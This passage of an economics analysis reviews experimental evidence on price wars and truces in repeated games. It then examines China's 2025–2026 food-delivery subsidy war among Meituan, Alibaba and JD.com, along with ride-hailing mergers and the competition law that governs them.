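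The entrant needs to sell at 37 or more to do better than staying out, since 7 × 43 − 250 = 51. If the incumbent charges 36, it earns 16 × 44 − 250 = 454, so it can keep the entrant out at a profit. Theory therefore predicts that nobody will enter, but many players in the experiment did. The incumbents typically responded with prices that were above their own cost but too low for the entrant to break even. This is good evidence that firms will use a cost advantage to exclude a rival, but we can learn little from it about a war in which both sides lose money.

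Edlin and colleagues also tried a rule that stopped the incumbent from cutting its price by more than 20 per cent after entry. An incumbent that had charged 50 could go no lower than 40, so an entrant could charge 39 and earn 9 × 41 − 250 = 119. Many more players entered under this rule, but the two firms then competed less fiercely than they did without it. Buyers still gained overall.

Predatory pricing was common when Heine and Sluijs (2026) had a dominant incumbent face one entrant in *Exclusionary Pricing by State-Owned Enterprises*. Firms often priced to exclude their rival, the rival then left, and the survivor charged monopoly prices. The study counted some pricing above cost as exclusionary, but firms also priced below cost in every version of the game, so the broad definition does not fully explain why Heine and Sluijs found more predation than Isaac and Smith.

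The incumbent's goal also affected the outcome. An incumbent that aimed for social welfare instead of profit priced more aggressively and drove entrants out. An inefficient state-owned incumbent failed to do so, and the more efficient private entrant eventually replaced it.

### How much trust does a truce require?

In the monthly table from the first section, a truce is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least one half. A firm that holds back still risks finding that its rival does not. Suppose A chooses between always subsidising and a trigger strategy that answers any breach with permanent war. It believes that B follows the trigger strategy with probability *p*, and otherwise always subsidises. With δ at 0.9, A's discounted average profits in millions a month are:

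| | B follows the trigger strategy | B always subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the trigger strategy** | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| **A always subsidises** | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A gains 0.8 from the trigger strategy if B also follows it and loses 0.1 if B does not. The strategy is the better choice if *p* is above one in nine. For other values of δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ.

This threshold helps predict what players do. Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, summarise Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's survey of repeated-game experiments. Players are more likely to cooperate, which here means holding back, when they need less confidence in the other player to try it. As a rule of thumb, cooperation can be expected when the threshold is below one half, which in the monthly table requires a δ above two thirds. When δ is between one half and two thirds,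 a truce is possible in theory, but the experiments suggest that most players would not risk it.

According to the same survey, three strategies account for most of what people do in these games: never cooperating, the permanent trigger strategy, and tit-for-tat. Players also cooperate less when they know which period will be the last.

### When today's choice changes tomorrow's market

In all those repeated games, the players face the same profits every period, unlike firms in a subsidy war. Vespa and Wilson built a simple game in which the players' choices can change what they earn later. Two players are in a market that is either poor or rich, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. The table gives their earnings in US cents.

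| | Poor market | Rich market |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 each | 200 each |
| One defects | 125 for the defector, 30 for the other | 280 for the defector, 130 for the other |
| Both defect | 60 each | 190 each |

The market starts poor. It becomes rich after both players cooperate, and becomes poor again only if both defect. The game has a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each period.

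If both players use the same Markov strategy, the only equilibrium is to cooperate in the poor market and defect in the rich one. The market then alternates between poor and rich, and each player earns a discounted average of 138.6 cents a period. Players who always cooperate average 175 cents, but to sustain cooperation they have to punish defections in the rich market, which Markov strategies do not allow.

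Each of 42 students played 15 such games. Vespa and Wilson estimate that in the last five games only about a fifth of the students followed the Markov equilibrium, while more than 60 per cent used strategies that lead to lasting cooperation when both players use such strategies. They then changed one feature of the game at a time, with new subjects.

| Change to the game | Estimated share of players following a Markov perfect equilibrium |
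|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Smaller gain from defecting in the rich market | 6% |
| A single defection makes a rich market poor | 6% |
| Small random changes in earnings | 14% |
| Chance alone decides whether the market is rich | 58% |
| A player's choice doesn't affect the other's current earnings; modest gain from defecting | 36% |
| The same, with a large gain from defecting | 70% |

When chance alone decided whether the market was rich, players in the rich market cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time in the last five games, compared with more than 50 per cent in the original game. So players in the original game had cooperated largely because they understood that defecting could make the market poor.

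Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, tested this more directly in a larger experiment, in which 252 students played under three rules. Under the first, the players' choices moved the market between poor and rich. Under the second, chance moved it, and under the third, it stayed the same throughout a game. In half of the sessions, defecting alone in the rich market earned 50 cents more and left the other player with 50 cents less. With this stronger temptation, lasting cooperation in the rich market remained an equilibrium only when the players' choices moved the market.

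The results closely matched that prediction. When the players' choices moved the market, the stronger temptation reduced cooperation only from 63 to 61 per cent. It reduced cooperation from 56 to 38 per cent when chance moved the market, and from 60 to 35 per cent when the market never changed.

Players also based their choices on what their partner had done. After both had cooperated in the poor market, a player who cooperated in the rich one cooperated again about 96 per cent of the time if the partner had also cooperated there. If the partner had defected, the figure was 24 per cent with the mild temptation and 17 per cent with the strong one. Across the whole experiment, an equilibrium in which players punish past defections matched 81 per cent of choices. The only Markov perfect equilibrium, in which players always defect, matched 48 per cent, slightly worse than random guessing.

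### One failed truce can spoil another

Under the rule that kept the market unchanged, the stronger temptation in the rich market had no effect on earnings in the poor one, so players who met in a poor market faced the same game in both kinds of session. Yet by the end, both players cooperated in the opening period of 55 per cent of these games when the temptation in the rich market was mild, and 32 per cent when it was strong. There was no such gap in their first game. Players who happened to have met in the rich market more often also cooperated less in the poor one, which suggests that they had learned to distrust each other in the rich market and carried the distrust over.

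The damage could also spread within a game. When the market switched between rich and poor at random, some pairs began by cooperating in the poor market. Of those who were in it in the fifth period, 79 per cent were still cooperating if the temptation was mild, but only 43 per cent if it was strong. They could have settled on defecting in the rich market and cooperating in the poor one, which would have been an equilibrium, but a defection in the rich market often ended cooperation in both.

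In a truce where firms compete in busy months and hold back in quiet ones, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, the firms may therefore find it hard to treat a fight in December as normal and hold back again in January.

Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024) found in *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* that when firms could legally cooperate in one market, they sometimes charged non-competitive prices in another. As their theory predicted, this was most likely when competition was neither very weak nor very strong. Two delivery companies that already cooperate lawfully in another business might therefore find a truce easier than two that don't.

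### Collusion that rarely lasts

Players were much less successful at cooperating in a game closer to a real industry. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition* (Salz and Vespa, 2020), 250 students played as firms that could leave a market and return. In half of the sessions, whenever two firms were in the market, each also chose between a low and a high output every period. In the version with the most to gain from cooperation, each firm earned 65 points if both chose low output and 10 if both chose high. If only one chose high, it earned 70 and the other earned 5. At the end of every period, each firm in the market received a private random offer for its assets, and each firm outside could pay a random fee to enter. The discount factor was 0.8.

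In the versions of the game where an equilibrium could sustain collusion, about half the players chose low output in the first period. Because players were paired at random, both chose low output in only about a quarter of pairs. Attempts to collude soon broke down, and successful collusion accounted for about 12 per cent of all output choices. After a failure, most players chose high output, as the Markov equilibrium predicts. A Markov model could therefore describe the market fairly well, even though many players started with a history-dependent strategy.

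Salz and Vespa point out that this fits the record of real cartels, which usually need communication or payments between firms to succeed. Their players could not communicate or pay each other, although with only two outputs to choose from, they could easily work out what a truce would look like.

Players also stayed in the market too long. In the version just described, the Markov equilibrium predicts that a firm whose rival is also in the market will stay for another period 36 per cent of the time, but players stayed 71 per cent of the time. The hope of collusion explains only part of this, because 54 per cent stayed even when the experimenters fixed output at the competitive level. Firms outside the market entered less often than predicted in most versions.

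This reluctance to move hardly changed with experience, and Salz and Vespa calculate that risk aversion could not explain it. They suggest that players struggled to work out the lowest offer they should accept and worried about selling too cheaply. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, players left at about the right time. A firm may therefore judge fairly well when to quit a simple contest of endurance but hold on too long when it is unsure what its assets are worth.

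### From the laboratory to the worked example

The same calculation of trust gives a striking result for the worked example. Suppose A and B have equal shares and neither pays a subsidy. If B would keep the truce until A broke it, each of A's customers is worth 100 if A holds back and 47.2 if it subsidises. If B is going to subsidise regardless, a customer is worth 38.8 if A holds back for a month before joining the war, and 40 if A subsidises at once. A should hold back if

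52.8p > 1.2(1 − p),

which means that *p* has to be above only 2.2 per cent, or about one in 45.

The truce should be easy to keep on this measure, but half of the players did not even try to collude in the version of Salz and Vespa's game where they had the most to gain from it. The threshold there was also about 2 per cent, ignoring entry and exit. Exit probably explains some of this, because a truce is worth less with a partner who may be gone next period. Exit would matter less between two large delivery companies that both expect to stay.

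Another reason for doubt is that a subsidy in the worked example attracts the rival's customers only from the following month, so it does not affect the rival's current profit. When Vespa and Wilson removed the effect on the other player's current earnings from their game, more players followed the Markov equilibrium and fewer cooperated in the rich market. The cause is uncertain, because players in those versions could earn the most only by taking turns to cooperate, which is harder to arrange than a truce. But Vespa and Wilson mention an experiment by Vespa in which simple joint cooperation was best, and most players still ended up in a Markov equilibrium. Real vouchers, however, can win orders on the same day, which makes a breach of a truce more obvious and may make firms readier to punish it.

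The number of possible states may also matter. A market share can take many values, and players have often followed Markov strategies in experiments with many states. But having more states does not seem to be enough on its own to make players use these strategies. Random changes in earnings in Vespa and Wilson's game increased the number of states from two to 22, and Markov play did not become more common.

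### The missing experiment

The laboratory evidence best supports the idea that people consider how their choices will change the market later. This helped players cooperate in Vespa and Wilson's experiments, because both gained when the market became rich. But when firms compete for market share, a firm that breaks a truce takes customers from its rival and keeps them, so players who understand this have more reason to fight. The high rates of cooperation in those experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often two firms would end a subsidy war.

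None of these experiments combines customers who stay with the firm that won them, losses in every period of the war, and rivals who both remain in the market after a truce. Vespa and Wilson, Salz and Vespa, and Edlin and colleagues also had only two firms in each market, so their results cannot show whether a third would break a truce. Subjects in the first two of these studies earned about $19 for a session of up to 90 minutes and could learn over 15 or 16 games. Two delivery companies have far more at stake and may fight only one such war.

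An experiment could test the worked example by giving two players 100 customers between them. Whenever only one player subsidises, a fifth of the other's customers would switch to that player permanently. The theory predicts that a player with 50 customers will keep a truce if breaking it would start a permanent price war, but that a player with 10 will break it.

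## What did China's food-delivery war of 2025 and 2026 show?

Before 2025, two apps delivered nearly all of China's takeaway meals, about 80 to 90 million orders a day. Meituan had 65 to 67 per cent of the market in 2024 and Ele.me, Alibaba's delivery app, had 30 to 33 per cent, according to estimates quoted by Eastland. Alibaba's local services were still losing money, and Eastland repeats a rumour that Alibaba had considered selling Ele.me.

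### A third firm enters

JD.com, an online retailer with its own delivery network, began recruiting restaurants on 11 February 2025. Those that joined before May paid no commission for the year. In April, JD.com said it would spend more than 10 billion yuan on subsidies over the following 12 months.

JD.com's founder, Liu Qiangdong, said in June that the company never had to profit from selling meals as long as it earned money from the supply chain behind them. 彻诺 also quotes Liu as putting cross-selling from delivery to JD.com's online shop at 40 per cent, and saying that the losses cost less than buying traffic from Douyin, China's version of TikTok, or from the internet company Tencent. These are reasons to sell meals at a loss even if Meituan never leaves the market. But the 40 per cent figure overstates what delivery added, because some of those customers would have shopped with JD.com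 anyway.

At the end of April, Alibaba then launched Taobao Shangou, a fast-delivery service inside its main shopping app, using Ele.me's restaurants. By mid-June, the service had nearly half as many daily meal orders as Meituan. On 2 July, Alibaba said it would put 50 billion yuan into it over 12 months. Three days later, Meituan took more than 120 million orders in one day, over 100 million of them for meals. Taobao Shangou soon reported more than 80 million orders in a day.

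Meituan had expected a long war but a much cheaper one. *外卖大战一年账单* (王, 2026) reports that Meituan forecast 15 to 20 billion yuan of extra subsidies for 2025 but spent about 40 billion in the last three quarters. 王 also reports that an Alibaba executive told investors there was no upper limit on delivery subsidies, because rivals must not find out where Alibaba would stop. A firm would make such a claim in a war of attrition where neither side knows the other's limit. A rival that believed it would have more reason to give in, but Meituan matched the subsidies.

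### From a summons to draft rules

China's State Administration for Market Regulation summoned the three companies on 18 July and told them to compete rationally. In August, Taobao Shangou reached its record of 120 million orders in a day with a promotion for the first milk tea of autumn. On 9 September, the regulator promised closer scrutiny of subsidies and said that the companies had made pledges after the summons, according to MLex's *China's SAMR vows tighter scrutiny of food delivery platforms over subsidy practices* (2025).

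Later that month, the regulator published draft guidelines on platforms' fees and promotions (Fan, 2025, *Food delivery platforms set for healthier growth*). In December, it issued a national standard for the industry. The standard was voluntary, but all three companies said they would follow it (Cheng, 2025, *New rules for food delivery sector*).

On 9 January 2026, the government's top antitrust body announced an inquiry into competition among the delivery platforms. In its statement, reproduced in 网易号's *美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖,集体表态* (2026), it complained that platforms were competing through subsidies and prices and controlling which restaurants customers see. In late March, the market regulator republished a newspaper article whose title said the delivery war should end. 王 reports that the market took this as an official call to stop.

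Draft rules followed on 17 June. According to 新华网's *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台* (2026), they would ban platforms from restricting competition through large, long-running subsidies, and from making restaurants join or pay for a campaign. Platforms would have to publish details of each campaign before and after it ran. 央视新闻's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026) adds that these details would include the amount, the source of the money and the likely effects on other platforms. Subsidies would have to come from lawful funds, such as a company's own operating profits.

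The regulator took comments until 17 July and said it would revise the rules and issue them promptly. It is unclear whether a final version had taken effect by early December 2026.

### When restaurants pay for the subsidy

The ban on charging restaurants matters because they were paying for much of the price war. 北京商报's *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026) describes a July 2025 order for a meal priced at 42.90 yuan. The restaurant paid 27.90 yuan of the discount, the platform paid 14.99 and the customer paid 0.01 for the meal. Beijing's regulator found a campaign in which a platform contributed as little as 1 yuan to a discount while the restaurant contributed 6, and a restaurant that received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18.

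A platform that can pass on part of the cost has less reason to stop. In the worked example, a firm that pays a subsidy of 7 gains by stopping alone for a month. If restaurants pay 2 of the 7, the firm earns 5 a month from each customer instead of 3. Stopping then saves 5 and loses

0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = 9,

so the firm carries on. An effective ban would therefore make stopping alone more attractive, even if it put no limit on the size of subsidies.

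The disclosure rule is meant to curb harmful competition, but it could also help the companies keep prices high. Perth's petrol stations learned to raise prices together when each could see its rivals' prices on a government website. If delivery platforms had to announce their campaigns in advance, none could break a truce by secretly launching a large one.

All three companies supported the draft. Their support doesn't show that they would have stopped without it, since firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also welcome a rule that made all of them stop.

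### The cost of the war

王 estimates that in the last three quarters of 2025 Meituan spent 40 billion yuan on delivery subsidies, Alibaba 70 billion and JD.com 35 billion, or 145 billion in all. 央视新闻 puts their extra marketing costs over the same nine months at 156.8 billion, and their lost profits for the year at about 173 billion. 彻诺's figures for extra spending up to June 2026 add up to 236 billion, but they cover whole companies, including costs unrelated to delivery.

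None of the three companies publishes a separate profit or loss for meal delivery. The closest measures for Meituan and JD.com are the results of the larger divisions that contain it. Meituan's division also covers in-store services and travel, and JD.com's also includes a discount-shopping business and operations abroad.

| Operating profit or loss, billions of yuan | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
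|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan, core local commerce | −14.07 | 5.67 | 5.70 |
| JD.com, new businesses | −15.74 | −9.85 | −9.64 |

Meituan has only partly recovered. Its division made a profit of 7.3 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网财经's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期* (2026), compared with 21.0 per cent in the last quarter before the war took hold. The whole company made a net profit of 2.07 billion yuan, after a loss of 18.63 billion a year earlier.

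JD.com's delivery loss had more than halved in a year, but it fell by only 7 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to 凤凰网财经's *京东三季度新业务少亏了61亿元，股价却一天跌了7%* (2026). The company aims to cut its spending on delivery substantially in 2027.

Alibaba spent about 35 billion yuan on delivery in the third quarter of 2025, according to 王. A year later, its revenue from instant retail (meals and other goods delivered soon after they are ordered) was 22 per cent higher, and its losses there had narrowed. Adjusted profit across its whole e-commerce business had risen by 243 per cent, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). That increase looks large partly because profit had fallen so far during the war.

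An analyst quoted by 王 estimated that Meituan lost about 2 yuan per meal order at the worst point and that its main rival lost as much as 6. At 65 million orders a day, a difference of 1 yuan in profit per order comes to about 5.9 billion yuan a quarter, slightly more than Meituan's whole division earned in the third quarter of 2026.

### How did the companies divide the market?

Estimates of market share conflict, as the table shows.

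| Period | Meituan | Alibaba | JD.com | Estimate reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 65–67% | 30–33% | very small | Eastland |
| October–December 2025 | 48% | 33% | 19% | ProMarket, from iResearch |
| January–March 2026 | 52% | 40% | 7% | Calculated from orders in 王 |
| November 2026 | 49–53% | 41% | not given | China Digital Retail Report, from brokers |

The figures for early 2026 come from an unnamed person at Meituan, who put daily meal orders at about 65 million for Meituan, 50 million for Taobao Shangou and 9 million for JD.com. The same person said the proportions had hardly changed since the previous quarter. If so, JD.com had about 7 per cent of the market in that quarter, when iResearch put its share at 19 per cent. The two estimates may count different kinds of order, but neither source explains the difference.

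The companies and the press also chose measures of market share that suited different stories. Alibaba said in 2025 that it led the market in orders delivered to people's homes. 每日经济新闻's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期* (2026), which is favourable to Meituan, puts Meituan at over half of all orders and over 60 per cent of their value even at the height of the war. Eastland writes that Meituan's share fell below half. A company can lead in value and trail in orders if its rival sells more cheap drinks, and drink orders were an important part of this war.

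Despite these conflicts, the estimates agree that Meituan lost much of its lead and Alibaba gained customers. They don't show that Alibaba's gains were worth more than its subsidies cost.

### Did the first company to cut lose customers?

JD.com probably cut its spending first. It did so in the third quarter of 2025, while Meituan's selling expenses stayed above 30 billion yuan a quarter until the end of the year, then fell to about 23 billion in early 2026. JD.com's orders fell from a peak of more than 25 million a day in June 2025 to about 9 million in early 2026.

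The fall of almost two thirds in JD.com's orders fits the theory that a firm loses customers if it cuts subsidies when its rivals don't. But it exaggerates the loss, because it compares a peak during a shopping festival with an average for a winter quarter. Alibaba was also increasing its subsidies from July, so JD.com might have lost many of these orders even if it had kept its own unchanged.

JD.com's later cuts went better. In the third quarter of 2026, its subsidy per order was clearly lower than before, yet its orders and users grew from the previous quarter, according to 澎湃新闻's *京东三季度收入增长3.5%* (2026). By then, its rivals had also reduced their subsidies. A customer who loses a JD.com voucher has less reason to switch to Meituan if Meituan's voucher has shrunk too.

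It is harder to tell whether Meituan or Alibaba cut first. 王 writes that subsidies tightened towards the end of the third quarter of 2025, when the head of Meituan's local business publicly called for a return to rational competition. By early 2026, Meituan's loss per order had fallen from about 2 yuan to 1, and its main rival's had fallen from as much as 6 yuan to less than 4. These losses also depend on courier costs and how much people order, so they don't measure subsidies exactly. But both companies' results improved while their shares of orders stayed much the same, as you would expect if they reduced their subsidies together.

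The three platforms together handled more than 200 million meal orders a day at one point in the third quarter of 2025 but only about 124 million in early 2026, so many of the lost orders did not go to a rival. Part of the fall was probably seasonal, since people buy more cold drinks in summer. The rest suggests that some people had ordered only because a drink was almost free.

A firm also has less reason to subsidise to deny its rival an advantage if the orders it would lose by stopping would not go to another firm. Spending at restaurants grew more slowly than the number of delivery orders. In July 2025, when subsidies were rising fastest, China's total restaurant revenue was only 1.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

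The case does not show how many customers would have come back to a company that stopped subsidising on its own, the decisive factor in the worked example. 每日经济新闻 writes that people who came for rivals' cheap drinks seldom stayed, but Alibaba credited good customer retention for part of its improved results in the third quarter of 2025. Each account favours one company, and neither gives figures for how long new customers stayed.

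### Promises without penalties

The companies' pledges in the summer of 2025 did not end the war. Meituan made an operating loss of more than 10 billion yuan in each of the third and fourth quarters. Subsidies were still one of the main reasons given for the antitrust inquiry in January 2026, a month after the companies promised to follow the new national standard.

In game theory, a promise with no penalty doesn't change each company's profits from subsidising, and customers will still go to whichever app offers more. The promise can help only if it makes each company more confident that the others will stop.

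The pledges may still have helped, although the evidence suggests they were not enough on their own. Subsidies began to tighten at about the time the regulator reported the pledges, and might have tightened later without them. The companies also knew that the regulator could take stronger action if they ignored it.

### An 80 per cent ceiling

The person at Meituan who gave 王 the order figures also said that the company wanted at that stage to cut subsidies while keeping its lead, and would accept a rival with up to 80 per cent as many daily orders.

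Meituan had 65 million orders, which put the ceiling at 52 million. Taobao Shangou had about 50 million, or 77 per cent of Meituan's total, so the aim was roughly to keep the existing division of the market. By this account, Meituan was not prepared to pay to win back the two-thirds share it had lost.

A ceiling of this kind can support a truce without any agreement. Meituan holds back while Alibaba stays below the ceiling and raises its subsidies if Alibaba exceeds it, so Alibaba has less to gain from a new campaign. The rule depends on orders rather than private vouchers. If Alibaba knows the rule, it knows roughly how much of the market it can have without prompting Meituan to raise subsidies.

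It is unclear whether Alibaba knew about or accepted the ceiling. It reported in August 2026 that Taobao Shangou had kept its share while earning more on each order, and in November that the share was still stable. Those reports would fit a company following such an arrangement, but also one that had found further growth too expensive.

Meituan may not have been enforcing the ceiling strictly, judging by figures from China's Singles' Day sales in November 2026. China Digital Retail Report gives daily averages of 62 million orders for Meituan's instant-delivery service and 52 million for Alibaba's, or 84 per cent of Meituan's total. Yet Meituan expected to earn clearly more on each meal order in the fourth quarter than in the second, provided that competition stayed rational, which a company about to start a new price war would not expect. But the November figures may include goods other than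 meals, in which case they are weak evidence about a ceiling on meal orders.

The calmer market is at most a partial truce. The companies still pay subsidies, JD.com still loses money on delivery, and Alibaba has told investors that it aims only to halve its instant-retail losses in the coming year. The war did not last at its 2025 intensity, but Chen's prediction of a permanent war could still hold for a milder one.

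### Why did the war calm down?

The companies may have stopped because the war had become too expensive. Each company's net profit fell by more than half in the third quarter of 2025, and they began to cut subsidies soon afterwards. But the decision to stop should depend on how much more each company would have to spend and what it could still win, not on the money it had already lost.

By the autumn, Meituan had probably learned that Alibaba would spend far more than Meituan had expected, and Alibaba had probably learned that Meituan would match its spending. The two were also closer in size, and each had probably found out how much a further gain in market share would cost. Learning these things can lead firms to end a war of attrition.

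Alibaba reported holding 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June 2026, so it had not run out of money. The old idea that the company with less money gives in first therefore explains little about its retreat.

Regulation could also have contributed to the recovery. The draft rules of June came too late to start it, since Meituan's managers said meal delivery was already profitable per order in April and May. But the summons and pledges of 2025, the January inquiry and the March call to end the war all came early enough to have helped. Meituan's selling expenses fell sharply in the quarter in which the inquiry began, although subsidies had started to tighten before then.

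A public statement from the regulator may have an effect beyond the threat of a fine. It reaches both companies on the same day and gives each a reason to expect the other to cut back, so they can stop together without exchanging promises. That would fit the stable shares of early 2026, but so would both companies independently growing tired of losses.

Another explanation is that Alibaba wanted the money for artificial intelligence. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) contrasts the 35 billion yuan Alibaba spent on delivery in the third quarter of 2025 with the 50.5 billion it invested a year later, mostly in AI infrastructure. A company with better uses for its money gives up more by spending another month in a price war.

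This explanation has weaknesses. Alibaba joined the delivery war two months after announcing a large AI programme in February 2025, so its interest in AI did not prevent the war. JD.com reduced its subsidies without any comparable shift to AI. If Alibaba alone had a reason to retreat, Meituan should have won back many of its customers, unless it chose higher profits. Meituan's reported willingness to tolerate a large rival suggests it did, but that evidence comes from one unnamed person.

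The three pressures affected the same companies at the same time, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. A second market with the same losses but no inquiry would help to separate them, but China's delivery war offers no such comparison. The companies' quarterly accounts also do not show which company would have kept subsidising if its rival had refused to cut back.

Rising costs may make the war harder to restart. Meituan earned less on each meal order in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, partly because it paid couriers more in the busy summer season and partly because an injury-insurance scheme for them had expanded nationwide in July. Profit per order had recovered by September. A lasting cost increase would favour the truce, as in the worked example.

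### From meals to groceries

As meal subsidies fell, the companies expanded into rapid delivery of groceries and other goods. By early 2026, Alibaba had about half as many daily orders for these goods as Meituan, according to 王. The value of Alibaba's non-meal online instant-retail sales grew by 40 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to China Digital Retail Report. Its supermarket chain, Hema, had more than 500 small local warehouses in June and planned to have 1,000 by the end of the year.

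Meituan agreed in February 2026 to buy Dingdong, a grocery-delivery company with more than 1,000 such warehouses, for $717 million. Meituan's own online supermarket was operating in 85 cities by the third quarter. 王 cites reports that all three companies had looked at buying another grocery chain, Pupu, though people close to Meituan said it had dropped out early because of the price.

Some of this expansion began before the meal war calmed down. JD.com had entered delivery for the sake of its grocery supply chain, according to Liu, and Meituan was already handling more than 18 million non-meal orders a day in April 2025. The companies therefore wanted this market before the regulator intervened, and spending less on meal subsidies left them more money for it.

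So far, Meituan's results show no losses like those of the meal war. The division that includes its grocery and overseas businesses lost 1.31 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as a year earlier, while its revenue grew by a third. The companies are competing through warehouses more than through vouchers, which may make this contest harder to stop. A company can withdraw a voucher overnight, but after opening a warehouse it has to pay rent and has a reason to keep filling orders.

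## What has ended subsidy wars, and what does the law allow?

China's delivery companies cut their subsidies while all three stayed in the market. In ride-hailing, some of Asia's largest subsidy wars ended when one company sold its business to another. A war can also end because a firm leaves, funding becomes too expensive, or the state limits what firms may spend.

### What each way out changes

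In the worked example, each customer brings in 10 a month before a subsidy of 6, and is worth 40 to either firm if the war never ends. A firm that stops subsidising alone for a month saves 6 per customer but loses 7.2. Each way of ending the war changes a different part of this calculation.

| What ends the war | What changes | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or sale | The buyer pays for customers whom the seller would otherwise lose | Each customer is worth 100 to the merged firm |
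| Exit | No rival is left to take customers | An equal-sized survivor's business grows from 40 to 200 per original customer |
| Dearer funding | Later profits count for less | With δ at 0.85, stopping alone saves 6 and loses 4.5 |
| Tacit truce | The rival stops too | Each customer is worth 100 |
| Legal limit of 2 on subsidies | Neither firm can pay more | Each customer is worth 80 |

Only more expensive funding makes a firm willing to stop subsidising while its rival continues. Under the legal limit, a firm that stopped alone would save 2 but lose 0.9 × 0.067 × 80 = 4.8 if customers respond in proportion to the cut, so both firms would keep paying 2 indefinitely. They earn more than before because the limit applies to both at once.

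Two warring firms can both gain from a merger on a wide range of terms. Suppose A has 20 customers and B has 80. In an endless war, A's business is worth 800 and B's 3,200, but the merged firm would be worth 10,000 even if its prices were no higher than the two firms' prices in a truce. A gains from any stake above 8 per cent, and B gains as long as A's stake is below 68 per cent. Unlike a truce, a merger also prevents either side from resuming subsidies on its own.

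### Two mergers in China

Didi and Kuaidi, two taxi-hailing apps, together spent about $700 million on a subsidy war in 2013 and 2014, according to Jiang, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. They merged in early 2015 in a deal that Fortune (2016) valued at $6 billion. A later Fortune article (2016) reported that the merged company had 99 per cent of taxi-hailing, but that the authorities did not investigate, on the grounds that taxi-hailing was a small part of the whole transport market.

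The peace was short. Uber was expanding in China with backing from the internet company Baidu, and Didi began recruiting private drivers to compete with it. Uber was soon losing $1 billion a year there, according to *Why Uber Couldn't Crack China* (Salomon, 2016). The trade site ChinaTravelNews cites an estimate that Didi lost at least 10 billion yuan in a year.

On 1 August 2016, Didi announced it was buying Uber's Chinese business. Uber, which had lost more than $2 billion in China in two years, received shares with a 17.7 per cent economic interest in Didi, according to eWeek's *Uber Sells Chinese Unit to China's Didi Chuxing Ride-Sharing Service*. The deal valued the combined company at about $35 billion, so Uber's interest was worth about $6.2 billion on paper, roughly three times those losses. A firm that sells for shares also profits if the buyer later raises its prices.

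Passengers and drivers lost subsidies, but the merger was only one reason. When the deal was announced, one driver told the online magazine Sixth Tone that the bonus for 12 rides had already fallen from 150 yuan to 40 in less than a year. National rules that took effect that November barred ride-hailing companies from offering rides below cost, according to the South China Morning Post's *Fewer cash subsidies after Didi-Uber merger, analysts say*.

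A year after the deal, Didi had cut drivers' bonuses and passengers' discounts, and rides were harder to get. In smaller cities, response rates to ride requests had fallen by an average of 30 per cent a year, according to Quartz's *One year after the Uber Didi merger its only getting harder*. But cities had also restricted who could drive. Beijing and Shanghai, for example, required drivers to be registered local residents.

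According to ChinaFile's *What's Next for Uber and Didi in China?*, the smaller company Yidao kept subsidising at first. That fits the theory that small firms have more reason to subsidise. Yidao's founder also feared that price-sensitive customers would leave if the subsidies ended.

Regulators took years over the case. The commerce ministry opened an inquiry after a complaint, because the companies had not applied for approval, though they could argue that their revenue was too low to require it. The largest possible fine was 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), according to Caixin Global's *One Year On, Didi-Uber Union Still Under Antitrust Scrutiny* (2017). That was a tiny fraction of what either company had lost.

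Shen (2018) reported in *China Conducts Monopoly Probe of Didi Uber Merger* that the deal had given Didi more than 90 per cent of the market, and that the regulator that had taken over merger control was still assessing it in November 2018. In July 2021 the regulator fined several internet companies 500,000 yuan for each of 22 unreported deals, eight of which involved Didi subsidiaries (Euronews, 2021). In December 2021, more than five years after Uber's sale, it began a new investigation of the sale itself, according to Trivium China's *Didi’s new antitrust probe* (2021).

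### Uber's sale to Grab

Uber sold its South-East Asian business to its rival Grab in March 2018 for a 27.5 per cent stake in Grab. The effect on fares is clearer here because Singapore's competition authority, the CCCS, investigated it. The CCCS found in *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) that fares after discounts rose by 10 to 15 per cent after the deal. Grab had about 80 per cent of the market.

Such a rise does not by itself prove harm, because fares would also have risen if both companies had stayed and reduced their discounts. The CCCS therefore asked what Uber would have done without the deal. Uber's internal documents showed that it would have kept operating in Singapore while it looked for a partner or another buyer, rather than simply closing, so the sale removed a competitor.

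The CCCS ordered Grab to stop tying drivers and taxi fleets to its app, and to keep its earlier fares and commission rates. But it did not tell Grab how much to spend on discounts and driver bonuses. Effective fares had risen partly because Grab had cut its discounts, so it could obey the order without lowering fares to what passengers had paid during the subsidy war.

The two companies had already agreed how to share any fines. Grab paid S$6.4 million. Uber appealed against its S$6.6 million fine and lost in December 2020, according to CCCS (2021). By then, the CCCS had lifted its orders on Grab because new transport rules also protected drivers' freedom to work for other apps.

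### Why the firms cannot simply agree

A merger can go ahead only if the regulator approves it or does not intervene. An agreement to stop subsidising would be cheaper and easier to reverse, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices.

Carmakers in China came up against this rule in July 2023, when sixteen of them, including BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge at an industry forum in Shanghai. The pledge included a promise not to disrupt the market with "abnormal" pricing, which could easily mean a promise not to undercut each other. Two days later, the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers withdrew the wording on prices because it conflicted with the country's antimonopoly law.

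The price war continued. Tesla cut the price of its Model Y in China the following month, and in May 2025 BYD cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34 per cent. The pledge might have failed even with its original wording, since it set no price or penalty.

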